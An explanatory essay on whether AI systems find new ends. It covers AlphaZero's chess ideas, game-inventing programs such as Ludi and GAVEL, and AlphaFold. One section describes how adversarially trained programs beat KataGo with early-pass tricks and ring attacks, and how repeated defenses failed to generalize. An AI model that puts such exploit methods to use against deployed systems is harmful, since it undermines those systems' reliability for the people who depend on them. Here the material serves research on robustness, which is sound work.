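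| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This error looks too small. The score on each concept can only change by a whole number of puzzles, and any set of changes that fits those counts has a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula, so the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

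The study also lacked a comparison group of grandmasters who practiced on ordinary difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues accept that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves, although they think this is less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept. A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how far the grandmasters came to agree with the program.

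Even with these limits, this is the best evidence that AlphaZero changed what seems important in chess. One grandmaster called an idea useful but "not natural", as one would expect if training and habit had directed players' attention elsewhere. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives material less weight and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They add that people and AlphaZero may also have slightly different aims, since a human player can try to exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, whereas AlphaZero learned to look for the best play.

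### Are these new ends?

Schut and colleagues distinguish AlphaZero's terminal goal, which is always the best result in the game, from its instrumental goals, which depend on the position. An instrumental goal, such as winning control of part of the board, is one pursued for the sake of another goal.

One can reasonably argue that AlphaZero's instrumental goals are new ends. Its search usually cannot reach the end of the game, so in practice it relies on its learned evaluation of positions. This evaluation can favor giving up several pawns in a long plan to gain space, even though nobody programmed it to give space that much weight. Many human aims are also intermediate. If a doctor persuades a hospital to care about clean water because it prevents infections, we would naturally say that she has changed the hospital's priorities.

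The objective doesn't fully determine AlphaZero's preferences. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times with the same rules and objective but different random starting points, then compared how each version replied to the Ruy Lopez, a much-studied chess opening. Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of the versions gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two favored the alternative almost as strongly.

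But AlphaZero values all these features only as predictors of winning. If positions with more space began to lose, further training would lower their rating. If DeepMind retrained the program on a version of chess in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins, it would learn to give away its queen, with no remaining preference for keeping it. A person who loves attacking chess, by contrast, may keep attacking after learning that it makes them lose games, in which case attacking has become an end in itself. The split over the Ruy Lopez is a weaker case than this, because neither preference appears to make the program win less often.

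This reply seems right, so AlphaZero's new evaluations are means to the end it was given. But the distinction between means and ends matters less when the objective is as broad as reducing deaths in a hospital, where a neglected predictor could point to a problem nobody was working on. A system that can learn new predictors could therefore help find problems, if its experience includes the relevant cases.

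### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo, like AlphaZero, learned through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's network when planning its moves, but it could not see or alter the network's weights.

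Their first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from making these passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

A newly trained adversary found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.

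The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version of KataGo when KataGo didn't search. It won 95.7 percent when that version ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play well above the best humans. Against the unprotected version, it won 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 simulations per move and 72 percent at ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

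Yet the adversary was bad at Go in general and lost to human amateurs. It had learned to exploit KataGo, and training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People could use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones.

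Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. The same adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. People have since beaten several other leading Go programs with ring attacks.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. This eventually made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues gave the adversary more training, its win rate recovered to 47 percent with a slightly different ring.

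*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from neighboring points, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board more directly. The table includes these results, the earlier ones from Wang and colleagues, and a figure from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organization FAR.AI.

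| Program attacked | Defense | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of this practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of this practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
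| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows do not give an exact ranking of the defenses. All the attackers used some form of ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which the December 2023 network needlessly gave away two stones and then could not legally recapture. This "gift attack" won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations per move but worked less well against deeper search.

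The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, one new adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. But the programs did not learn a general defense against this class of attacks. Small changes in the size or contents of a ring could defeat them again, whereas a person can explain a general defense to a novice.

KataGo's 2026 release added support for transformer networks, which are generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Their greater strength is not a good reason to assume that the weakness is gone, since both the superhuman versions of KataGo and the professional-level transformer that Tseng and colleagues built still had it.

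### Why self-play leaves blind spots

Wu suggested that KataGo had learned to count the empty points around a group by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same points again and judges the group safer than it is. The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the whole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play another likely cause.

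Go programs have difficulty with large, vulnerable rings partly because such rings are rare. Wu estimated that they occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Suppose one training position in 2,000 contains such a ring, and the network predicts +0.98 for a player who should lose, where the correct value is −1. The squared error is about 3.9, but it adds only 0.002 to the average over all positions. If the average error on other positions is 0.3, reducing that error by 1 percent would lower the overall average more than correcting every ring would.

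Self-play can also leave the error uncorrected. Both players use the same network, so if one forms a vulnerable ring, the other is likely to evaluate it as safe too and is therefore unlikely to attack it. The ring then survives, its owner may well win, and the result enters the training data as evidence that the position was good. Search offers only limited protection, because it relies on the same network.

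Learning from self-play, as AlphaZero does, removes the risk that a program will overlook moves because people rarely play them. But it introduces the risk that the program will overlook positions that its own style of play rarely produces, however well it plays elsewhere. Training against varied opponents might help, but somebody would have to decide what kinds of variety to include.

The ring attack also showed that KataGo was wrong about what leads to a win. It kept pursuing positions that it rated highly but that were in fact losing. This could be taken to mean that it had come to value those positions for themselves, which would challenge the claim that a learned evaluation is only a means. But evidence about winning was enough to start correcting the error, because KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions changed dramatically once Wu added such positions to its training.

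The adversary came closer to finding a neglected problem. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Although their program discovered the ring attack itself, the researchers had decided that KataGo's weaknesses were worth looking for, and they rewarded the program for beating it.

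A program could have used two clues to find the weakness without an adversary. KataGo's predicted chance of winning swung wildly in some of the games it lost, and deeper searches evaluated the decisive positions more accurately. In the 2019 interview, Silver observed that babies learn a great deal by playing "in the absence of a final goal", and said that AI systems should be able to do the same. A Go program that explored in this way might build rings just to see what happened to them. To count as finding a problem, it would also have to recognize that its surprising losses in those positions were worth investigating.

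## Programs that change or invent games

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in *Dædalus*, Demis Hassabis proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by asking whether a system could "invent a game as elegant as Go". AlphaGo would not pass, since it only found a new strategy for Go. By artificial general intelligence, Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He said he would want to see several such inventions before he considered a system even a candidate.

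A Go program can score any strategy by how often it wins, but the inventor of a game has no such score and has to decide what the players will be trying to do. A successful new game therefore gives its players a new end. Before Go existed, for example, nobody had a reason to surround empty points with stones.

Anyone can make a new game by adding a row to a chessboard. Browne and Maire (2010), in *Evolutionary Game Design*, observe that it is easy to create games and harder to predict which ones will interest people. An engineer can test a new aircraft wing in a wind tunnel, as *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* points out, but a game designer has no comparable instrument. Hassabis told Manyika that DeepMind looks for problems with a vast space of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Game design meets the first two criteria but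 lacks a clear objective.

A measure of elegance could supply the missing objective. Browne's *Elegance in Game Design* relates elegance to a game's simplicity, clarity and efficiency, and describes simple computer models for estimating it. But if a program passed Hassabis's test by maximizing Browne's estimate, the program's end would have come from Browne, even though the players had gained a new one. So the source of the program's standard for a good game also matters.

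### AlphaZero under altered rules of chess

DeepMind had already used AlphaZero to study new rules. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik trained a fresh copy of the program on each of nine variants of chess.

The study addressed a problem that people had already noticed. Professionals were drawing a high percentage of their games, and some games ended while both players were still following moves they had prepared at home. The researchers say that none of the nine rule changes was new either, and Kramnik had publicly championed one of them, chess without castling, in 2019. The researchers left the board and the pieces alone to keep the symmetry and aesthetic appeal of the original game.

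For each variant, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. The researchers counted the draws and calculated White's expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. To measure variety, they took the probability p(s) that the network gave, before any search, to each possible sequence s of the first 20 moves (ten for each player), and calculated

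H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely openings that would give the same variety. If a player has four equally plausible moves, exp(H) is 4. If one of the four has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, exp(H) is only about 1.2.

The table gives some of the results, with White's score taken from the slower games.

| Variant | Rule change | White's expected score | Plausible openings | Kramnik's judgment |
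|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | None | 50.8% | 2.6 trillion | |
| No-castling | Neither side may castle | 51.3% | 1.0 trillion | Potentially exciting, as both kings are often exposed |
| Torpedo | Pawns may always move one or two squares | 54.0% | 1.3 trillion | Appealing to tactical players |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins | 51.1% | 4.0 trillion | A minor change |
| Self-capture | Players may take their own pieces | 50.8% | 1.4 trillion | Entertaining |
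| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also move sideways | 50.5% | 685 trillion | Very complex, at times "alien" |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 50.3% | 82,000 trillion | For players who like slow, strategic games |

No variant was best on every measure. Torpedo, No-castling, Stalemate=win and a milder version of Torpedo had the fewest draws, but they gave White the largest advantage. Variety tended to fall as draws became rarer, probably because sharper games leave fewer playable moves. Somebody therefore has to decide how much unfairness or repetition to accept for a livelier game, because AlphaZero was not trained to make that choice.

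Tomašev and colleagues left the question of aesthetic value to Kramnik because they thought numbers could not fully measure it. His judgments sometimes differed from the statistics. Stalemate=win was among the most decisive variants in AlphaZero's games, but Kramnik thought it would make little difference at the top level, where a defender can nearly always manage without stalemate. The statistics for self-capture chess were much like those for classical chess, yet he liked the variant because sacrifices are attractive to watch. AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning, but it did so because its training did not reward a quick win, not for aesthetic reasons.

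AlphaZero's contribution was to find out how each game would be played. It estimated that a rook is worth about 3.6 pawns in Torpedo chess, compared with 5.6 by the same method in classical chess, and that a knight is worth less than two pawns in Pawn-sideways chess. Players would otherwise have needed years to learn such things, and the researchers estimate that the program simulated decades of human play in a day. The project's goal, according to *Kramnik And AlphaZero*, an account written for Chess.com, was to reignite interest in chess. People chose that goal, set the rules and made the final judgments. AlphaZero would count as having found a new end only if it had suggested a rule change or singled out a variant as worth playing.

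### How Ludi bred new games

Ludi, which Cameron Browne built for his 2009 doctoral thesis, could itself change the rules of games. *Rules and mechanics*, a textbook chapter by Nelson, Togelius, Browne and colleagues, places it in a line of earlier programs. In the early 1990s, Barney Pell's METAGAME produced random chess-like games as fresh tests for game-playing programs, without trying to pick out good ones. Hom and Marks later had a computer play each new chess variant against itself and rejected those in which one side won too often. Ludi went further, using self-play results to decide which games to breed from.

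Ludi represents each game as a short program made up of ludemes, Browne's term for units of game information such as "a hexagonal board" or "four in a row". The ludemes form a tree, so Ludi can replace one branch with another.

1. Ludi keeps a population of games ranked by score, and chooses two fairly good ones as parents.
2. It combines parts of their rule trees, which might put the board of one game together with the winning condition of the other. It then makes random mutations, such as changing a four to a five.
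3. It throws away any offspring that breaks the grammar of the language, takes too long to play, ends too often in a draw or is too similar to a game already in the population.
4. It names the survivors, using letter patterns from a list of Tolkien-style names.
5. It plays each one against itself many times, scores it and adds it to the population.

The score drew on 57 measures of three kinds. Some applied to the written rules alone. Others used the trial games' results to check that a game was balanced and of reasonable length. The rest tracked how each player's prospects rose and fell during play. A game had drama, for example, if the eventual winner spent several moves in a losing position before recovering.

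Sorenson and Pasquier (2010), in *The evolution of fun*, say that Browne gathered these criteria from psychology, subjective aesthetics and correspondence with game designers. In the abstract of his thesis, Browne describes experiments that tested whether the measures correlated with people's rankings of games, and whether the correlations could guide the search for new ones. None of the measures based on the written rules turned out to be useful, so Ludi could assess a game's quality only by playing it.

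Ludi evaluated games by predicting how much people would like them. This is a better standard than one designer's opinion, and it allowed the program to find good games that no designer had thought of. But it also limited the search to qualities that people already enjoyed in existing games.

### Yavalath and its near relations

In a week, Ludi produced 1,389 new games. Nelson and colleagues report that 19 were playable and two were exceptional. The better known is Yavalath, in which two players take turns to place stones on a hexagonal board with five cells along each side. The whole of the winning condition is

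(end (All win (in-a-row 4)) (All lose (in-a-row 3)))

A player wins by making four in a row, but loses by making three in a row first. The second rule prevents players from building a line of three and then extending it, so they can only make four by filling a gap. If White has two stones, an empty cell and a third stone in a line, White threatens to win by filling the gap, and Black has to play there. If that move also makes a line of three black stones, Black loses. Good players set up sequences of these forced replies.

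Yavalath was the first game that the Spanish publisher Nestorgames released, and by August 2016 users of the website BoardGameGeek had ranked it among the top 100 abstract games. Players were surprised that a computer had designed something so simple and enjoyable. Human designers were less impressed, and saw programs as little threat as long as the games they produced were so lightweight.

The other exceptional game was Ndengrod, now called Pentalath, in which players try to make five in a row but can also capture surrounded stones, as in Go. According to Nathan (2018), in *Cameron Browne's "Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games"*, it was the most liked of the evolved games, and Yavalath came second. Nelson and colleagues also consider it the deeper game, but say that its rules put beginners off. So even people who agree that both games are good use more than one standard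 to judge them.

Ludi also missed a good game that people would have recognized. In its game Lammothm, players capture stones as in Go and try to connect opposite sides of the board. A rule that lets stones connect diagonally nearly ruins the game. Without that rule, Lammothm becomes Gonnect, which the chapter calls one of the very best connection games. A person who knows such games can see that Lammothm is promising and that one change would fix it. Ludi could have found the change only by a lucky mutation, because its score did not distinguish a bad game from a nearly excellent one.

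Other programs judged games by different standards. In 2008 Togelius and Schmidhuber scored simple arcade games by how much a learning program improved at them, on the theory that much of the fun of a game comes from learning it. Halim, Baig and Zafar (2014), in *Evolutionary Search in the Space of Rules*, also started from theories of entertainment, but scored board games by their length, the intelligence they required, the movement of the pieces and the use of the board.

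A third program, Michael Cook and Simon Colton's Angelina, tested new player abilities for a platform game by adding each one to an otherwise impossible level and checking whether the player could now reach the exit. It came up with a simple teleport, then found that a player could climb a wall by repeatedly teleporting into it and jumping, a technique nobody had programmed. But an ability that carried the player straight to the exit would also have passed this test, even though it would have ruined the game.

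### GAVEL and a wider search

In *Brief interview with Dr Cameron Browne* (Nathan, 2018), Browne himself called Ludi "depressingly limited in the range of games" it could express and play well. Its successor, Ludii, is a language that can describe more than 1,000 board games from around the world. In *GAVEL*, Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) used Ludii to build a system that searches a much larger space of games.

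Random mutations seldom make sense in a language this rich, so GAVEL uses a language model to make the changes. The model learned from 574 existing games to fill in bracketed expressions that had been removed one at a time. To invent a game, GAVEL deletes part of an existing one and uses the model to generate a replacement. It starts with 14 games that the model was not trained on, because otherwise the model might just restore the original text.

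GAVEL's search keeps many different games, not only the best one. Ludii describes each game by 510 features, such as whether the two sides have different pieces. GAVEL compresses these features into two numbers and uses them to place the game on a grid of 1,600 cells. A new game enters the grid if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the game already there. An unusual game therefore competes only with similar games, which partly addresses Stanley's worry that a search for the best will discard useful stepping stones.

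Games that do not run or cannot be played receive negative scores, as do those that are badly unbalanced or give the players too few choices when the moves are random. For the rest, GAVEL plays ten games between search programs and takes six measures, each between 0 and 1. They are the balance between the players, the share of games with a winner, the share that finish, the share of turns that offer a choice, the share of the board that gets used, and how often a searching player beats a random one. The final score is their harmonic mean,

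fitness = 6 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₆)

which punishes a single bad result. A game with five measures at 0.9 and one at 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.77 but a fitness of only 0.39.

Todd and colleagues ran GAVEL three times and compared it with the same model without the search and with GPT-4o, a general language model. The table shows the average number of cells that each method filled with playable games that met the minimum criteria. A cell is "new" if no game in the Ludii collection occupies it.

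| Method | All cells | Cells with fitness above 0.5 | New cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 118 | 107 | 27 |
| Same model, no search | 89 | 83 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 81 | 17 |

GAVEL's lead in new cells was not statistically significant with only three runs. The researchers say that a high score is far from enough to show that a game is interesting. They relied on human experts who knew the Ludii collection well to play the promising games and pick out the good ones.

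The experts' picks included YavaGo, a descendant of Yavalath in which five in a row wins, four in a row loses and players capture surrounded stones as in Go. It closely resembles Pentalath, which has the same winning line and the same kind of capture. Two programs built about 15 years apart had produced similar combinations of rules, and people had admired both games. The combination may be especially good, or both programs may only have been recombining games that people already like.

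GAVEL's scoring would probably have rejected Go itself. To save time, GAVEL stops every trial game after 50 moves per player and counts it as a draw, but a full-sized game of Go usually takes about 100 or more moves per player. If every trial reached the limit, Go would receive the minimum score of 0.01 for both winners and finished games, and its fitness could not exceed 0.03. Todd and colleagues acknowledge that the limit excludes many potentially interesting games. So a program using GAVEL's standard could not pass Hassabis's test by inventing a game as long as Go, however elegant the game was.

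### Where the test stands

More recent systems use language models more freely, but people still supply most of the standard for judging games. *ScriptDoctor* (2025) has a model write small puzzle games, with games by human authors as examples. It corrects code that fails to run and uses search programs to play the games. *CoBG* (2026) learns from players' reviews how to design, criticize and revise board game rulebooks.

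Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence*, had a language model invent games and write the code for them, then trained other programs to play them by self-play. The language models being tested play against these programs. As with METAGAME, the games are meant to test machines, so a game can succeed even if people don't want to play it again.

A model that could predict which games people would enjoy could replace GAVEL's experts. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked models how fair and how much fun 121 simple games would be, most of them new variants of noughts and crosses, and compared the answers with those of more than 450 people. Some models agreed with people more closely than others did. The people had not played the games, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that a model could predict their first impressions.

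Related work on chess puzzles has had the same difficulty with taste. A team led by Google DeepMind devised measures of a puzzle's appeal and trained a system to produce puzzles that scored well on them. The Spectator found many of the puzzles intriguing but no match for the work of talented human composers.

None of the systems described here has produced a game with a standing close to Go's. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said that the AI systems of early 2026 did not yet have the creativity to ask the right question, which he called the hardest part of science. But his test also takes a long time to apply. Go's reputation rests on many centuries of play, and its depth is not obvious from its rules. AlphaZero's chess variants suggest that self-play could reveal a new game's depth within days, but people would still need much longer to decide whether they loved it.

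### How people invent games

Most people could not invent a game as elegant as Go either. *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (Collins, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied 484 games that ordinary people had made up. Each person first rated noughts and crosses and ten related games for fun or fairness without playing them, then had at least a minute to invent a game they would find fun.

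People borrowed heavily from what they had just seen. Of those who had seen a game in which one player moves twice in a turn, 18 percent invented a game with multiple moves, compared with 3 percent of those who had not. About 92 percent of the boards were square. Ten people submitted ordinary noughts and crosses. But 4.8 percent asked players to make a shape, such as an L or a plus sign, which none of the examples did. People who spent longer on the task tended to produce more novel games.

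The researchers suspected that people do more than recombine examples, and that they also imagine how a new game would play. They tested this with a model in which the probability of inventing a game g is proportional to

exp(log P(g) + θ × U(g))

Here P(g) is a language model's estimate of how likely the game is to come to mind after the examples. U(g) is an estimate of how much fun the game should be, based on simulated games between novices. θ sets how much this evaluation matters, so if it were zero, people would submit whatever comes to mind.

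The best fit was θ = 5.7, and the model explained the invented games much better with the evaluation than without it. With this value, if two games are equally likely to come to mind but have fun scores of 0.6 and 0.4, people are about three times as likely to submit the first as the second. Collins and colleagues caution that people may have decided a game sounded fun without imagining any play. Nobody paid participants more for a better game, and the researchers never saw the ideas that people rejected.

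The process nevertheless resembles GAVEL's, since both involve proposing a variation on known games and then evaluating it by simulated play. The participants' standard came largely from others. The researchers told them to aim for fun, and the participants had presumably learned what fun was like from a lifetime of other people's games. Even Browne's standard has a history. He told Nathan that as a teenager he got hooked on a chapter about the game Hex in a book by Martin Gardner, and wondered how such simple rules could produce such depth.

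People inherit standards for what makes a good game too, so an inherited standard should not by itself disqualify a program as an inventor. A more useful difference is whether the inventor can revise the standard. A designer who finds a game dull even though it meets their standard can change the standard. Communities of players can too. Stalemate was a win in shatranj, a medieval ancestor of chess, and later players decided that it should be a draw. Ludi and GAVEL used the same measures from their first game to their last. The participants in the study did not show that they could revise their standards either, but only because each of them submitted a single game and never played it.

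A program could move towards a new view of what matters by looking for what GAVEL's experts disliked in the high-scoring games they rejected, and adding a seventh measure for it. But it would still only be predicting existing human taste better. The evidence would be stronger if a program kept recommending games its users did not yet like, for reasons nobody had given it, and the users came to agree after playing them.

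## How AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and who set it the problem

Unlike the games AlphaZero learned, which people invented, proteins are products of evolution, so AlphaFold's correct predictions are facts about nature. But biologists had already spent half a century defining the problem, measuring the structures AlphaFold learned from and agreeing on how to score a prediction.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Living things use 20 main kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters called its sequence. Inside a cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Hemoglobin can carry oxygen, for example, because its shape holds iron-containing groups in place.

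Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but measuring its structure can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. By then, biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins by experiment, out of billions with known sequences.

### How biologists turned folding into a contest

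In the mid-twentieth century the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, removed the chemicals and found that it folded back into its working shape. He proposed that a protein's sequence is enough to determine its structure. If he was right, a program should be able to predict the structure from the sequence alone.

Anfinsen also assumed that each sequence has one working shape. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) points out that many proteins have several, and that some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered, have no stable shape. The question DeepMind took over, "what is this protein's structure?", therefore suits some proteins better than others.

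The known answers came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive founded in 1971 (PDB-101, *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB*). Researchers deposit structures there after measuring them with X-rays, magnetic resonance or electron microscopes. In *Starting at Go*, an essay for the Lasker Award that AlphaFold's creators received, Rothman (2023) writes that their success was built on this work and on earlier statistical methods.

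Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has largely defined what counts as success in predicting protein structures. Every two years, experimenters supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and teams still could not accurately predict the structures of difficult proteins.

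One of CASP's main scores, GDT_TS, lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many amino acids are close to their measured positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å) of their correct positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If a prediction puts 50 percent of the amino acids within 1 Å, 70 percent within 2 Å, 90 percent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, it scores 77.5. Somebody had to decide that these distances mattered. A drug designer might care only about a few atoms in one pocket of the protein, and those atoms hardly affect the score.

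When DeepMind entered CASP in 2018, the problem, the data and the scoring method already existed. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives the first AlphaFold's total score as 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group. DeepMind then replaced that system with a completely different design for the 2020 contest.

### From related sequences to a structure

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for evolutionary relatives of the protein and lining up their sequences. The alignment contains clues about shape, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. Suppose the protein has a positive charge at position 12 and a negative charge at position 80, which attract each other. If relatives with a negative charge at position 12 nearly always have a positive charge at position 80, the two positions probably touch. The program also looks up the measured structures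 of a few relatives, if there are any.

The network then works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, where the network builds up information about how the two relate in space. A protein of 200 amino acids has 40,000 such entries.

DeepMind's Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, repeatedly updates both tables. The blocks use attention, in which the network calculates how much each entry should draw on the others. Correlated mutations in the alignment change the entries for pairs of positions, and those entries then affect how the network processes the alignment.

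The network also compares pairs of amino acids in triangles. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. Jumper and colleagues arranged the calculations around triangles because all the pairs have to fit together in one three-dimensional object. The network still had to learn from data how to use this arrangement.

Next, a part of the network called the structure module converts the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate body with its own position and orientation, and starts them all at the same point. Over several rounds, it moves and rotates them and calculates the angles of the side chains, which stick out from the protein's backbone. The amino acids don't have to stay connected during this process, so the network can correct one section of the chain without moving the others.

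The program then feeds its output back through the same network to refine it. To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues extracted an intermediate shape after every block in four passes, 192 shapes in all. For one protein, the network reached the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the parts until nearly the end. The network cannot check the intermediate shapes against a real protein, though the process looks rather like a search.

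### How training scores a prediction

AlphaFold 2 learned mainly through supervised learning. It predicted structures from the PDB, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the errors.

To measure an error, the training procedure picks one amino acid and lines up its predicted position and orientation with the measured ones. It then calculates how far each atom in the prediction is from its measured place, and caps the large distances. It does this for every amino acid in turn and averages the results:

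loss = average of min(d(k, i), cap) over all amino acids k and atoms i

Here d(k, i) is the error in atom i when amino acid k is lined up. Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and the network predicts both halves perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong. When the procedure lines up any amino acid, the atoms in that amino acid's half have no error. Predicting each half correctly therefore keeps the loss to at most half its maximum.

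The full loss has several other terms. For one of them, the researchers hide some of the amino acids in the alignment and the network must predict them, which helps it learn which mutations occur together.

DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on proteins whose structures nobody had measured. An early version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the researchers kept the parts predicted with high confidence. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 percent of its examples from these predictions and 25 percent from the PDB. This considerably improved accuracy, although training on the PDB alone could already produce high accuracy.

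The program gives each amino acid a confidence score, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. The score predicts how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbors will match the measured distances, and the network learned to predict it from the same training examples. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, chains with a score of 90 had an average true accuracy of about 89. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.76, so the score is a useful guide but can be wrong about a particular protein.

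The network learned some regularities about proteins that DeepMind did not program into it. The structures it predicts contain hydrogen bonds, which help to hold proteins together, although DeepMind gave it no formula for scoring them. It also arranged the side chains correctly around a zinc atom in one CASP protein, even though it does not predict the zinc itself. What it learned is comparable to AlphaZero's learned evaluation of space in chess, and in both cases the learning helped the program reach an objective that people had set.

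### How accurate AlphaFold 2 was

At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. Across all atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein.

The program also did well outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that entered the PDB after its training data ended and had no close relatives in that data. Its median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This was higher than its error in CASP, perhaps partly because the test used whole chains, whereas the CASP figure is for separate sections.

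John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, called the structure-prediction problem "largely solved". Randolph's *Scientific American* article *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* explains that much of structural biology remains unsolved, including how proteins change shape as they work.

### What later systems added

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It had little room to improve on AlphaFold 2 for single proteins. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports average scores on 12 single-chain proteins of 0.825 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.838 for AlphaFold 3, where 1 is perfect.

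The table summarizes how the field as a whole did at CASP16, in 2024, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | For most, as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows |
| Groups of proteins | Median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between proteins |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight, despite a promising new method |
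| Small molecules attached to proteins | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold 3, but an average of nearly 2 Å |
| RNA | Poor unless a related structure was available, and no better than traditional methods |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | An accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape for one of ten |

New systems have since made progress on some of the harder tasks. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test with small molecules. In May the biomedical institute Biohub released ESMFold2, which builds on a protein language model. According to Biohub (2026), that model was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.

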